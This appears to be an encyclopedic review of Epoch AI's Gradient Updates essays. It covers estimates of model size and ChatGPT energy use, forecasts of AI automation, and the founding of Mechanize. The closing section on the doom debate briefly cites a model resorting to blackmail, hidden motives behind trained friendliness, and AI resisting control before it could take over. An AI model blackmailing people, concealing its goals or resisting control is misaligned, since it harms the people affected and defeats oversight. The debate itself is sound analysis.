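# Epoch AI's Gradient Updates newsletter: its opinion essays and how their claims have held up

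## The newsletter and its first estimates, December 2024 to February 2025

Gradient Updates is a newsletter of signed essays about artificial intelligence, started in December 2024 by Epoch AI, a nonprofit research organisation. Epoch mostly keeps databases of AI models, chips and data centres, tests what new models can do, and writes reports on where the trends lead. In the newsletter, by contrast, an author takes one question, often one whose answer AI companies know but do not publish, and reasons towards an estimate or a forecast. Some of the results spread widely. An estimate of the electricity a ChatGPT query uses became a common reply to a figure ten times higher, and a run of essays in spring 2025 forecast a slow and broad automation of work. Three of the authors then left to found Mechanize, an automation startup.

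### Format, authors and vocabulary

Epoch says its mission is to improve society's understanding of the trajectory of AI. In early 2025 it left its fiscal sponsor, the charity that had legally housed it, and became an independent nonprofit with its own board. In its 2025 impact report, Epoch AI (2026) listed 21 full-time staff, $10.3 million raised and $5 million spent. Some of the companies it studies also pay it for work. OpenAI commissioned a set of research-level mathematics problems, and Google DeepMind commissioned a report on AI in 2030.

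Ege Erdil, then a senior researcher at Epoch, led the newsletter and wrote most of the early issues. In *Announcing Gradient Updates* (2024), he explained that he wanted it to be less formal than a paper and more substantial than a news brief, with a single topic each week. The first issue was about how American export controls on chips had affected Chinese AI, and the second was about the size of the leading language models.

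Epoch AI states on the index page of *Gradient Updates* that the posts "reflect the views of their authors" and that Epoch as a whole does not necessarily endorse them. An essay's argument therefore belongs to whoever signed it, even when its numbers come from Epoch's databases. In practice, the distinction is slightly less clear. The essay on ChatGPT's energy use has one author, who credits two colleagues with substantial help and uses "we" for their collective judgment, and Epoch later listed the estimate among its highlights of the year.

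By 2026, Erdil no longer dominated the newsletter. That year's issues are by Anson Ho, Josh You, Greg Burnham, Epoch's director Jaime Sevilla and Jean-Stanislas Denain, and many have two or more authors. Denain leads Epoch's Insights Team, according to *Debating RSI, the US-China Gap, and Jaggedness with JS Denain* (Lambert, 2026).

Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* (2025) gives 37 issues for 2025 as of 23 December, and the impact report in January gives 40. The number of Data Insights, Epoch's short studies built around one chart, also rose from 36 to 38 between the two dates, so the later count probably includes the last days of the year. The two formats together drew nearly half a million views on Epoch's website, and Epoch had 10,300 newsletter subscribers.

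It is unclear whether the newsletter still exists under its old name. In early December 2026, the newest newsletter entry on Epoch's own list was from 27 August. But signed essays continued to appear on Epoch's Substack through September and into October, including Owen and Bye (2026), *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, which appeared under the heading Gradient Updates on 9 October. That essay summarised a longer piece that Epoch's website classes as a report. The newest items on Epoch AI's *Our latest work* are all reports, Data Insights or topic overviews. The Epoch Brief, which was still coming out in November, is a separate digest of Epoch's publications.

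The essays share some vocabulary. *Training compute* is the number of arithmetic operations in a model's final training run, measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations. Ostrovsky's *What you need to know about AI energy use* (2026), an Epoch overview, puts recent frontier runs at around 10²⁶ FLOP. Because chips differ in computing power, Epoch counts them in *H100 equivalents*, each equal to the computing power of a single Nvidia H100. For example, the roughly 800,000 Google-designed TPU chips that Broadcom shipped in the third quarter of 2026 came to 2 million H100 equivalents. *Annualized revenue*, or run rate, is recent revenue scaled up to a year, so a company that takes in $1 billion in a month has an annualized revenue of $12 billion. A person's *timelines* are a forecast of when AI will reach a stated milestone, usually given as a median date. Erdil's main milestone was the full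 automation of remote work.

### How big is GPT-4o?

Erdil (2024), in *Frontier language models have become much smaller*, concluded that leading language models had shrunk by late 2024. A model's size is its number of parameters, the values that training adjusts. He estimated that OpenAI's GPT-4o had about 200 billion parameters and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet about 400 billion. OpenAI's earlier models had grown from 117 million parameters in GPT-1 to 175 billion in GPT-3 and, by the figure Erdil used, 1.8 trillion in GPT-4. If that trend had continued, the models of late 2024 would have had close to 10 trillion.

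Neither company had published a parameter count, but both had published prices, and anyone could time the output. To produce each token (a chunk of text, about three quarters of a word), the chips must fetch the model's parameters from memory and do arithmetic with them, so a bigger model ties up more hardware per token. A provider can trade speed against cost. Processing many users' requests in one large batch is cheap because a single pass through the parameters serves all of them, but it is slow for each user. Small batches are fast but expensive. A high price or slow output alone therefore shows little about a model's size, but it is hard to serve a huge model both quickly and cheaply.

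GPT-4 cost $60 per million output tokens. GPT-4 Turbo cost $30 and ran at up to about 55 tokens per second, while GPT-4o cost $10 and ran at 100 to 150. Erdil compared these figures with an internal Epoch model of serving costs, which assumed a price of $3 an hour for an Nvidia H200 chip and calculated the achievable combinations of speed and cost for GPT-4 and scaled-down copies of it. By this comparison, OpenAI would need a model about an eighth of GPT-4's size to serve GPT-4o comfortably at over 100 tokens per second. Erdil based his estimate of 200 billion parameters on this result and said it could easily be off by a factor of two.

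The weakest part of the argument is its assumption about markup. A price sets an upper limit on what a token costs to produce, provided the company isn't selling at a loss, but the true cost may be far lower. For Claude, that limit is barely informative. Sonnet cost $15 at around 60 tokens per second, and Erdil conceded that a very optimised setup might break even serving the original GPT-4 at that price and speed. He got down to 400 billion parameters by assuming that Anthropic charged well above cost, and by noting that Sonnet hardly slowed down on inputs of 100,000 tokens. He called the result a guess. He had firmer evidence that small models could perform well enough, though it didn't show what OpenAI and Anthropic had built. Mistral Large 2 and Llama 3.3, whose sizes are public at 123 billion and 70 billion parameters, outperformed the original GPT-4 on a combined benchmark index.

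Erdil gave several reasons for companies to build smaller models, starting with demand. After ChatGPT and GPT-4, running models became a large part of companies' costs, and small models are cheaper to run. Training compute is roughly proportional to active parameters times training tokens, so a developer can use more compute by training a model of the same size on more text, as Meta did between Llama 2 70B and Llama 3 70B. It can also distil, which means training a small model to match a larger one. The scaling laws that Kaplan and colleagues published in 2020 favoured big models for a given amount of compute, but the "Chinchilla" results of 2022 shifted the balance towards smaller models trained on more data. Two other reasons were reasoning models, which write long working before they answer and so gain more from quick, cheap tokens, and synthetic training data, which gives a developer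 a way to spend compute without enlarging the model.

Erdil did not expect models to keep shrinking, because the Chinchilla correction could happen only once and he doubted that demand would jump so fast again. He gave an 80% chance that most next-generation models, due in the first half of 2025, would have more parameters than GPT-4, and a 60% chance that frontier model sizes would then grow less than tenfold over three years. These forecasts are hard to score while companies don't disclose parameter counts. Debate later resumed over a related quantity, GPT-5's training compute.

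### From operations to watt-hours

Josh You soon used the size estimate to calculate how much electricity a ChatGPT query takes. In Epoch AI's *How much energy does ChatGPT use?* (2025), he got about 0.3 watt-hours (Wh) for a query to GPT-4o. In early 2025 people commonly said that a query took 3 Wh, ten times as much as a Google search. The 3 Wh came from a 2023 article by Alex de Vries, and the search figure from a 2009 Google statement.

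| Step | Assumption | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Operations per token | 2 FLOP for each of 100 billion active parameters | 2 × 10¹¹ FLOP |
| Operations per query | 500 output tokens | 10¹⁴ FLOP |
| Chip time at full speed | H100 peak of 9.89 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second | 0.1 seconds |
| Chip time in practice | 10% of peak | 1 second |
| Power draw | 1,500 watts per chip with server and building overhead, at 70% load | 1,050 watts |
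| Energy | 1,050 watts for 1 second, at 3,600 watt-seconds to the watt-hour | 0.29 Wh |

The first line is based on Erdil's December estimate of GPT-4o's size. GPT-4o is probably a mixture-of-experts model, in which each token passes through only part of the network. Josh You used 400 billion total parameters, the top of the plausible range, and assumed that a quarter were active. Using Erdil's central figure of 200 billion with the same active fraction would halve the answer.

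The assumption of 10% utilisation raises the result more than any other, and it is again based on a price. Llama 3.1 405B needs about 8 × 10¹⁷ FLOP for a million tokens. On an H100 rented at $2 an hour and running at its peak 8-bit speed, that would cost 22 cents. Hosting companies charged $3.50 on average, though they compete to serve this freely downloadable model and so presumably earn thin margins. Josh You attributed the gap to idle capacity and rounded it to a factor of ten. The actual factor is about sixteen, but the rounding is harmless because the table uses the 16-bit peak, which is half the 8-bit peak, and against that the same prices imply utilisation of around 13%.

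Most of the difference from de Vries's figure comes from the length of the answer. He relied on an industry estimate that assumed 4,000 tokens of input and 2,000 of output (about 1,500 words). The average reply in a large set of real chats was under 270 tokens, so even 500 is generous. De Vries also assumed an older chip, the A100, running at maximum power, and a model with 175 billion parameters.

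Josh You acknowledged that other reasonable assumptions gave estimates from 0.1 Wh up to between 1 and 4 Wh, an upper range that includes the old figure. Long inputs use much more energy, because standard attention compares every token with every other, so the computation grows with the square of the input's length. He estimated about 2.5 Wh for a query with a 10,000-token document and almost 40 Wh for one with 100,000 tokens, though that energy is used only once per upload and better algorithms could reduce it. On five questions from his own chat history, OpenAI's reasoning models o1 and o3-mini generated about 2.5 times as many tokens as GPT-4o. He thought they were still much less popular, but said a shift towards them might raise the energy use of the average chat.

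### What the companies' figures confirm

On 10 June 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the average ChatGPT query uses about 0.34 Wh (quoted in Willison, 2025). Epoch's year-end review describes its own estimate as "later corroborated by Sam Altman". Altman's figure supports the order of magnitude but not much more, since he gave no method. Mytton, in *ChatGPT energy usage is 0.34 Wh per query*, noted that Altman did not say which model he meant, what counts as a query, or whether the total includes cooling or training.

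Google's figure is much better evidence. Elsworth, Huang and colleagues metered the machines that serve the Gemini assistant and found that the median text prompt used 0.24 Wh in May 2025 (*Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale*, 2025). The AI chips used 0.14 Wh of that, the host computers' processors and memory 0.06, and idle reserve machines and building overhead 0.02 each. The figure excludes training, outside networks and users' own devices. The 1,500 watts per chip in You's estimate also covered servers and building overhead, so the two totals are reasonably comparable, although they describe different models on different chips.

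Google's 0.24 Wh is a median, so multiplying it by the number of prompts would not give the company's total. Elsworth and colleagues ranked Google's models by average energy per prompt and took the figure for the model that served the middle prompt. They chose this method because a small share of prompts, some of them very long, uses a disproportionate amount of energy. They also reported that the median had fallen 33-fold in a year, which implies nearly 8 Wh in May 2024. If other companies' energy use per prompt fell even roughly as fast, de Vries's 3 Wh may have been less wrong for early 2023 than it looked two years later.

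Oviedo, Kazhamiaka and colleagues at Microsoft (2025) estimated in *Energy Use of AI Inference, Efficiency Pathways, and Test-Time Scaling* that large models on H100s use a median of 0.31 Wh per query, with an interquartile range of 0.16 to 0.60 Wh. Like You, they calculated this from assumptions about hardware and throughput, so the two results agree partly because the methods are similar. More usefully, they also estimated that the median rises to 3.91 Wh when the output is 15 times longer, as it can be with heavy reasoning. If one query in ten were that long, total energy demand would more than double.

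By 2026, Epoch's estimate had risen. Ostrovsky puts a 100-word prompt to a free chatbot at around 0.6 Wh, including a share of the energy used to develop the model, which You's estimate had left out. That is still less than a microwave uses in ten seconds. Ostrovsky writes that agents use substantially more, but gives no figure.

In *The real energy use of agentic AI* (The Climate Brink, 2026), climate scientist Zeke Hausfather estimated the energy used by his own work with AI agents. An agent such as Anthropic's Claude Code plans, runs code, reads the results and tries again, calling the model at every step. Over eight weeks, Hausfather typed 1,138 prompts, which led to more than 14,000 model calls and 3.2 billion tokens. He estimates that this used 170 kilowatt-hours, with a range of 70 to 330, or about 150 Wh per prompt, roughly 600 times the energy of a median chat prompt. He considers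 the chatbot figures "basically right" but less and less representative of how people like him use AI.

About 96% of Hausfather's tokens came from the agent re-reading its own earlier context. Nobody outside the companies knows how much energy this re-reading uses, so he assumed that a re-read token uses a tenth as much as a fresh input token, the same ratio as their prices. He took one of his three conversion methods from Couch's *Electricity use of AI coding agents* (2026), which based its per-token figures on Epoch's work. Couch's median session used about 41 Wh and Hausfather's about 600, mostly because Hausfather ran far larger jobs.

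Josh You had calculated that ChatGPT needed about 12.5 megawatts to answer a billion messages a day at 0.3 Wh each. Ostrovsky puts the power demand of all AI computing in mid-2026 at tens of gigawatts. Ten times as many ChatGPT messages, at twice the energy each, would need only a quarter of a gigawatt.

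## The case for slow and broad automation, March and April 2025

In spring 2025, many people at AI companies expected AI to master research first, including research on AI itself, and to transform the economy through the resulting discoveries. Ege Erdil argued against this in two Gradient Updates essays, the first written with his colleague Matthew Barnett. He expected AI to spread gradually through ordinary jobs, at a pace set mostly by the supply of chips, and thought it would take about twenty years to automate all remote work.

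### Research and ordinary work

In *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*, Erdil and Barnett disagreed with Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Sam Altman of OpenAI, who had all named scientific research as one of AI's main benefits. They accepted that a technology that could do all research but nothing else would probably add at least a few percentage points to annual economic growth. But they thought the same technology would be worth more doing other work.

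Erdil and Barnett's main evidence was the history of American productivity. Output per hour of work grew by about 1.9% a year between 1988 and 2022. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics attributes 0.2 percentage points of that to privately funded research and development (R&D). They added another 0.2 for public research, which brings R&D to about 20% of the total. Roughly half of the growth came from capital deepening, meaning more equipment and buildings per worker. The rest came from sources such as better management, learning on the job and the spread of existing knowledge.

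On the essay's figures, 1% more labour raises American output by about 0.6%, perhaps five times the effect of 1% more R&D, and the country spends about 20 times as much on all labour as on research labour. Companies also have less reason to use their AI systems for research because others build on the results, which leaves the company that did the work with only part of the benefit.

The 20% figure probably understates research's contribution to growth. Companies buy more equipment per worker partly because someone has invented equipment worth buying, but this kind of accounting attributes the resulting growth to capital. Erdil and Barnett anticipated a related objection, writing that even if research drove all the growth that extra labour and capital don't explain, published estimates would still give it only half of labour's effect on output. That is a better argument than the 20% figure,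 though both are based on an economy in which researchers are scarce and expensive.

They also doubted that research would be easy to automate. They took 14 tasks that an American occupational survey lists for medical scientists and marked those that a system could do by abstract reasoning alone, in which they included writing, coding and mathematics. Only six qualified, including writing articles and grant applications, and only one of the five most important did. The tasks that didn't qualify included handling toxic materials, preparing tissue samples and directing studies. They found a similar pattern when they had GPT-4.5 label the tasks of 12 research occupations.

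These labels are guesses, and medical science is a convenient example because so much of it happens in a laboratory. AI researchers work at computers, so for them the argument has to rely on other skills the essay lists, such as operating software, coordinating with colleagues and keeping a long project on course. Erdil and Barnett thought that an AI with all of those skills would already have taken over many jobs that are more routine than research. They therefore predicted that several disruptive waves of automation would displace workers and change public opinion before AI brought about explosive economic growth or rapid medical progress.

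Readers who disagreed gave several reasons why companies might automate AI research early anyway. AI researchers are very expensive, so even a costly AI system could be worth using in their place. Research also tolerates errors better than surgery does, since one excellent idea can make up for many bad ones. AI companies know the work well, have years of internal records to train on, and face little regulation. The order in which jobs are automated could therefore depend more on which ones the companies most want to automate than on which are hardest.

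Some of the same readers argued that research could matter most strategically even if its share of the economy stayed small, because a country that automated research on AI, chips and weapons would gain more power than one that automated its shops and offices. They also complained that the essay overlooked a separate feedback loop, in which AI designs better chips and then runs on them. Erdil and Barnett had mentioned the chip industry, but only to say that speeding it up would require AI to spread through the whole supply chain.

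Others thought the essay undervalued cures for disease and cheap energy. Barnett answered that technological progress depends on much more than formal R&D, including infrastructure, tools and the labour that puts inventions to use. He claimed that automating R&D alone would raise output by much less than automating labour broadly, and added that he expected AI to match or surpass people at virtually every task in the long run. This is a reasonable defence of his claim about output, but it doesn't answer the strategic objection.

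### Complementary inputs

The most important objection for people with shorter timelines was that there could be a software-only singularity, a feedback loop in which AI improves its own software faster and faster on a fixed stock of chips. Better algorithms would let the same chips run more automated researchers, who would find still better algorithms. Epoch had earlier concluded that such a loop was about as likely as not if research effort was the only input to progress.

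Erdil and Barnett thought that condition was probably false, because AI researchers need computing power to test their ideas. They pointed out that, of the fields they had looked at, AI had both the fastest growth in experimental computing power and the fastest software progress, each around three- to fourfold a year. If research effort and computing power are poor substitutes for each other, extra researchers eventually end up waiting for chips.

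Economists measure how easily one input can replace another with the elasticity of substitution. The scarcer input limits output if the elasticity is below 1, but enough of the other input can make up for the shortage if it is above 1. Nobody had a good estimate for AI research, so Erdil and Barnett borrowed a figure of 0.7 for labour and capital in American manufacturing. They wrote that an elasticity this low would end a software-only singularity before it had improved efficiency tenfold.

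The essay doesn't show the calculation, but a standard formula illustrates the idea. Let K be the computing power available for experiments, L the research effort and Y the pace of software progress, all equal to 1 today. With equal weights on the two inputs and an elasticity of σ,

Y = (½K^ρ + ½L^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ.

For σ = 0.7, ρ is about −0.43. Now hold K at 1 and increase L. Because ρ is negative, L^ρ shrinks towards zero, and Y approaches (½)^(1/ρ), or about 5. Ten times the research effort gives 2.4 times the pace, a thousand times gives 4.5, and an unlimited amount gives about 5. The ceiling changes enormously with the elasticity:

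| Elasticity of substitution | Highest possible pace with computing power fixed |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 times today's |
| 0.7 | 5 times |
| 0.83 | 32 times |
| 0.91 | about 1,000 times |
| 1 or more | no ceiling |

On 4 April, Tom Davidson replied in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). He reconstructed the argument with the same formula, rounding ρ to −0.4, and got a ceiling of about six. He wasn't sure where "less than an order of magnitude" had come from. The formula limits only how fast software improves, so five times today's pace could still produce a total gain of far more than tenfold if it lasted for years. The loop fizzles out only if ideas also keep getting harder to find, slowing research again after it reaches the ceiling.

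Davidson's better objections were to the 0.7 figure. Economists estimate such figures from cases where the ratio of labour to capital varies by perhaps a factor of two, whereas a software-only singularity would change it by many orders of magnitude. Estimates over longer periods tend to be higher, because companies reorganise production around whatever has become plentiful. The figures also measure what happens when a factory hires more workers, not when its workers become smarter or think faster. Finally, more efficient algorithms make experiments take less compute, so the same chips can run more of them.

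Davidson also answered the objection that only experiments close in size to the largest models count, and that algorithms don't increase their number. He said that the largest training runs had grown faster than the world's total supply of chips over the previous decade, so there were enough chips for fewer such experiments, yet algorithmic progress had not slowed. He guessed that the true ceiling was above 30.

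Another critic pointed out that the formula treats researchers and computing power symmetrically. If unlimited researchers can speed progress up only about fivefold, then unlimited computing power with a fixed number of researchers can't speed it up any more than that. Someone applying the formula when researchers had only an abacus would have concluded that modern chips could barely help them. The 0.7 may hold for small changes to today's mix of inputs, but it is hard to believe for the much larger changes at issue here.

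In August, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to estimate how easily computing power and researchers substitute for each other in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* They used 27 company-years of data from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024 to see how the ratio of research computing power to staff changed as chips became cheaper relative to wages. A large shift towards computing power would imply that it substitutes well for staff. Their basic model gave an elasticity of substitution of 2.58, which means that limited computing power puts no ceiling on progress. Their second model assumed that researchers need experiments near the size of the latest models. It gave an elasticity of about zero, which means that extra researchers achieve nothing without more computing power.

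The second result is especially uncertain because Whitfill and Wu had no direct data on research compute. They assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on one report about OpenAI in 2024. This assumption holds the number of frontier-sized experiments constant, and they warned that it could make the estimate badly wrong. The basic model has the same gap in its data and also leaves out growth in the size of experiments. The first attempt to measure the parameter therefore supported both sides, and people's views on the software-only singularity still depended on which model they found more natural.

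### Twenty years to full automation

In *The case for multi-decade AI timelines*, published on 26 April, Erdil (2025) gave a median estimate of about 20 years until remote work is fully automated, and a 30% chance that it would happen within ten. He noted that most people in the field, and many at Epoch, expected it sooner.

No benchmark measures how close AI is to doing all remote work, so Erdil extrapolated revenue instead. He first estimated how much revenue would correspond to full automation. Labour receives about 60% of American GDP, and jobs that people can do from home account for 46% of wages, which comes to about $7.4 trillion a year. The United States is about a quarter of the world economy, so the global figure would be roughly $30 trillion. He lowered this to $20 trillion because other countries have fewer such jobs.

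He then looked at Nvidia, whose public accounts cover sales to most of the industry. Buyers spent about $100 billion on its GPUs in 2024, and reaching $20 trillion would take between seven and eight doublings, or seven to eight years at recent growth rates. But since early 2023 Nvidia's annualized revenue had risen by a steady $20 billion or so each quarter, so its percentage growth was falling. If revenue kept rising by that amount, it would take centuries to reach $20 trillion. Erdil assumed something in between, with the growth rate falling by about 30% at each doubling. He based this on the internet industry, whose revenue doubled about every year in the 1990s and, by his count, has doubled at most twice in real terms since.

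A calculation separate from Erdil's chart shows how much this slowdown matters. Suppose revenue first doubles in one year. At a constant growth rate, seven doublings take seven years. If the rate falls by 30% after each doubling, the second takes 1.4 years, the third 2, and the seventh 8.5, so all seven take 26 years. An eighth would take another 12.

Erdil wrote that the exact 30% wasn't essential, since any slowdown would lead to multi-decade timelines. On this calculation, that is wrong. The seven doublings would take about 10 years if growth slowed by 10% per doubling, and 15 years if it slowed by 20%. His conclusion holds only if growth slows substantially as well as soon.

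The choice of revenue series matters just as much. One reader started with the AI companies' own revenue, about $20 billion a year and tripling annually, and assumed they would capture only a tenth of the value they created. That lowers the threshold to $2 trillion, which the trend would reach in a little over four years. Another reader objected that Nvidia's revenue measures what companies spend on AI, so it could rise sharply without AI automating anything. Because defensible answers range from four years to centuries, revenue trends can do little to settle the question. Erdil's forecast rests mostly on his reasons for expecting a slowdown and for doubting that anything would prevent it.

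A software-only singularity could prevent slow and broad automation. Erdil had already argued against the likelihood of one, and he now added that many algorithmic improvements work only at large scale, so software progress might stall if the supply of chips stopped growing. He called his arguments "not very strong" and gave about a 10% chance that, in the next decade, software progress would speed up tenfold for at least a few months while the stock of chips no more than doubled. He also thought a singularity was about as likely as not if his objections failed, which suggests that he gave them about a 20% chance of failing.

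In the Forethought note, Davidson had given a 10–40% chance of a software explosion that multiplies effective training compute by 100,000 within a year. Erdil's tenfold acceleration, from a base of three- to fourfold growth a year, is about the same speed, but he required it to last only a few months and set a ten-year deadline. They may have disagreed more about the argument than about the probability, and Davidson found it hard to tell whether their overall conclusions differed.

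### Chips and brains

Erdil also thought people underestimated how many chips full automation would need. He relied on Moravec's paradox, the observation that many tasks that are easy for people, such as walking or tidying a room, are hard for computers, and vice versa. The usual explanation is that evolution optimised movement and perception for hundreds of millions of years but had almost no time to optimise arithmetic. Erdil wrote that computers are billions of times faster than people at arithmetic, but only about a thousand times faster at translation and less than ten times faster at the online research that OpenAI's Deep Research agent does. He expected this advantage to keep shrinking as AI took on more agentic work.

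He concluded that AI would at first need at least as much computing power as the brains of the people it replaced. He put a human brain at 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, about the peak speed of one H100, and all human brains together at nearly 10²⁵. At the end of 2024, Nvidia's datacentre chips had a combined speed of about 4 × 10²¹, equivalent to four million brains. If chips kept getting cheaper at the current rate and the world spent $10 trillion a year on them, the total in 20 years would be about 10²⁶, ten times that of all human brains.

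This is a much stricter test than his premise requires. Remote workers are a minority of humanity, so datacentres would match the computing power of their brains well before they matched everyone's. The comparison also assumes that AI uses computing power about as efficiently as a brain does, though Erdil said nobody knows whether it does. One reader argued that companies could pay extra to run AI much faster than people and use it where speed matters most, such as in AI research, long before they had enough chips to replace every remote worker.

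Erdil's last piece of evidence was revenue per chip. The AI industry took in perhaps a few tens of billions of dollars a year and had a few million H100 equivalents, or about $10,000 a year for each, close to the world's average output per person. The figure had hardly changed since ChatGPT came out, even though the models had improved greatly. He took this as a sign that AI was not yet far more productive than a typical worker.

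Revenue of $10,000 per chip may instead mostly reflect the price of renting chips, which is about $17,500 a year for an H100 at $2 an hour. Companies compete to rent out chips and to sell access to models, so prices tend towards costs however useful the output is. The revenue figure also excludes whatever customers gain beyond what they pay.

### Two authors, two timelines

Erdil and Barnett agreed about how automation would unfold but not about how soon. In an Epoch podcast episode released on 28 March 2025 (Grilo, 2025, *Is it 3 Years, or 3 Decades Away?*), they compared their median forecasts for when economic growth would first exceed 5% a year for a couple of years running. Erdil's median was about 35 years away and Barnett's was 10 to 15. Barnett thought he might have the shortest timelines at Epoch, and that Erdil had the longest. The long forecast in the April essay was therefore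 Erdil's alone, and readers could accept the case for broad automation without accepting that forecast.

Barnett was impressed by how quickly AI had mastered board and video games in the late 2010s, language in the early 2020s, and now mathematics. He reasoned that if only three or four such fields remained, AI would master them in 10 to 15 years at the same pace. Erdil replied that the last decade's progress had taken about nine orders of magnitude more computing power, an increase that nobody could repeat. He also distrusted any count of the remaining fields, because every time AI mastered a supposedly decisive skill, people noticed another one that it lacked.

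Erdil thought the most important missing skill was agency, the ability to carry out a plan and adapt it when something goes wrong. He gave the example of a puzzle in which one of a row of numbered files contains a password. If a file is empty, so are all the files with lower numbers, so the password must be in the last one. Reasoning models that could solve hard mathematics problems opened files at random, incurring a penalty each time. Barnett had seen similar failures when he tried using OpenAI's Operator agent for routine tasks on a website. He thought the bigger obstacle was that models lost track of long conversations and projects, and that this might be solved within a few years. Erdil agreed that solving it could be worth trillions of dollars a year.

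Erdil extended Moravec's paradox to explain why agency might take so long. If people differ enormously in a skill, evolution probably hasn't optimised it, and machines can easily overtake humans. Chess programs needed better software and about 100,000 times more computing power to go from the level of an average club player to that of a world champion. Nearly everyone can use a fork or assemble furniture, which suggests that those abilities are close to optimal and hard for machines to match. He admitted there were counterexamples.

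His own forecasts varied. On the podcast he said it would take about 30 years to build an AI that could do any remote job, down from the 40 he gave in a discussion in November 2023. Four weeks later, in his essay, he gave 20 years for the full automation of remote work, which is if anything a harder milestone, and did not explain the change. That same month, while he and Tamay Besiroglu were launching Mechanize, Dwarkesh Patel interviewed them under the heading "AGI will take another 3 decades".

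Erdil also acknowledged that he had underestimated AI revenue growth. In 2023 he had thought a leading AI company might need ten years to reach annual revenue of $30 billion to $100 billion, but by March 2025 he expected it by 2028 or 2029. He considered this error more informative than his underestimate of progress in mathematics. Still, he said faster revenue growth would change his mind less than AI suddenly becoming competent at Pokémon games whose walkthroughs it had never seen.

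## Three authors leave to found Mechanize, April 2025 onward

On 17 April 2025, Erdil and Barnett announced Mechanize, a company built on their argument that most of AI's value lies in ordinary work. They founded it with Tamay Besiroglu, who had also co-founded Epoch and was its associate director. Barnett had already left Epoch. Besiroglu and Erdil were going to stay "for another month or so", according to *A tech founder is getting skewered online* (Dyos, 2025). Erdil was therefore probably still on Epoch's staff when his timelines essay came out nine days after the announcement. Epoch later said that Besiroglu and three other employees had left for Mechanize.

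### What Mechanize makes

The founders said they would build simulated work environments, benchmarks and training data. The environments are for reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task many times and training strengthens the behavior that scored well. This requires a realistic setting for the task and a way to grade the result. In an example from Epoch AI's later explainer on the industry, a model gets a working copy of Excel and some raw data, and has to make a pivot table of revenue by region. A grader then compares the table with a reference solution.

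Mechanize sells such environments to the leading AI labs and doesn't train models itself. It began with software engineering tasks, such as adding a feature or debugging an application, but its long-term goal is to automate all valuable work.

This plan follows closely from what the founders had published. They wrote in the announcement that AI models were unreliable, handled long contexts badly and couldn't carry out long plans. Erdil and Barnett had discussed much the same weaknesses on Epoch's podcast in March. If those weaknesses keep AI out of most jobs, training data that fixes them is worth a great deal. The founders put the potential market at $60 trillion a year, the total pay of the world's workers.

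The plan fits less well with Erdil's view that the pace of automation depends mostly on the supply of chips. If he is right, better training data can speed up automation only by a limited amount. The plan could still be a good business, since even a small speed-up would be worth a lot of money.

### Whether faster automation is harmful

Many people who worried about AI were dismayed. Holly Elmore, who runs the campaign group PauseAI US, called Besiroglu a traitor. Zvi Mowshowitz (2025) collects most of the other public criticism in *You Better Mechanize*. Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute praised the founders' work at Epoch, but thought automating most labour would be a huge loss for most people and would contribute to runaway growth in AI's intelligence. Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher, was more worried about gradual disempowerment, in which people lose influence over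 society as AI takes over the work that made them needed. He considered automating the economy without a solution to this as reckless as building superintelligence without a plan for controlling it.

The company also had defenders. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk at Cambridge, welcomed a push towards specialised AI because he thought general superintelligence was much more dangerous. One of Mechanize's investors said he was less concerned about economically useful AI than about the "geniuses in a data center" that the big labs wanted. But the founders had promised systems that could complete long, loosely defined tasks, coordinate with others and change priorities when something went wrong. Richard Ngo, a former OpenAI researcher, replied that this was one of the least specialised AI products he had heard a company pitch. Ngo's argument was stronger, because an agent with those skills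 would be useful in an AI lab as well as in an accounts department.

Mowshowitz thought the founders and their critics disagreed largely about when superintelligence would arrive. If it is decades away, as the founders believed, automating practical tasks sooner mostly makes people richer, but if it is close, the same work leaves less time to prepare for it. The founders could therefore consider their decision obviously good while their critics considered it terrible. The case for Mechanize thus relied on a minority forecast.

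The founders' main reply was that they expected full automation to cause explosive growth, with much higher living standards and goods that nobody can yet imagine. When TechCrunch asked about wages, Besiroglu said they would rise because people would be more valuable in complementary roles that AI could not perform. He added that people also have income from rents, dividends and government welfare, so they could be better off even if wages fell.

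The point about wages holds for partial automation, but full automation would leave no complementary roles. The point about other income is stronger, but such income helps only people who own property or whose governments decide to support them. Kulveit worried that people whose labour nobody needs may not be able to count on that support.

Others thought the alarm was exaggerated because startups often announce wild ambitions and usually fail. That was a reasonable guess in April 2025, but Google's interest in the company the following year makes it look weaker.

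### "Unfalsifiable stories of doom"

On 25 November 2025 the founders published a longer reply, *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2025). They wrote that critics had told them their work would destroy the world, but that there was no standard argument to answer, so they answered a recent book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that AI trained with anything like current methods will end up with alien preferences, and that once it is more powerful than humans it will kill everyone as a side effect of pursuing those preferences.

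Barnett and colleagues objected that the book offers almost no evidence from existing systems. The closest they found was a list of six cases in its online appendix, including a model that resorted to blackmail and a chatbot that called itself "MechaHitler". They replied that these behaviours were rare and recognisably human, and so poor evidence of alien drives. Yudkowsky and Soares say that a model's friendliness reveals little about its motives, because its developer trained it to seem friendly. The founders compared this to suspecting that a colleague who brings in homemade cookies plans to poison the office. Any act of kindness is compatible with a hidden plot, they argued, but the plot is implausible without specific evidence.

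They also rejected the book's analogy with evolution. Yudkowsky and Soares think that nobody could have predicted from natural selection that humans would enjoy ice cream, and that an AI's preferences will be just as hard to predict from its training. But natural selection acts only on the genome, which contains none of what an animal learns during its life. Gradient descent, which trains neural networks, adjusts every parameter directly. The founders thought that this was closer to how a brain learns, and that a child who grows up where everyone condemns lending at interest will predictably condemn it too.

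Finally, they disputed that humanity gets only one try at making superintelligence safe. They argued that AI will pass through a long period in which it can resist control in some circumstances but can't take over the world, and that developers can find and fix problems during that time. They gave Microsoft as an example of something that already has this intermediate level of power.

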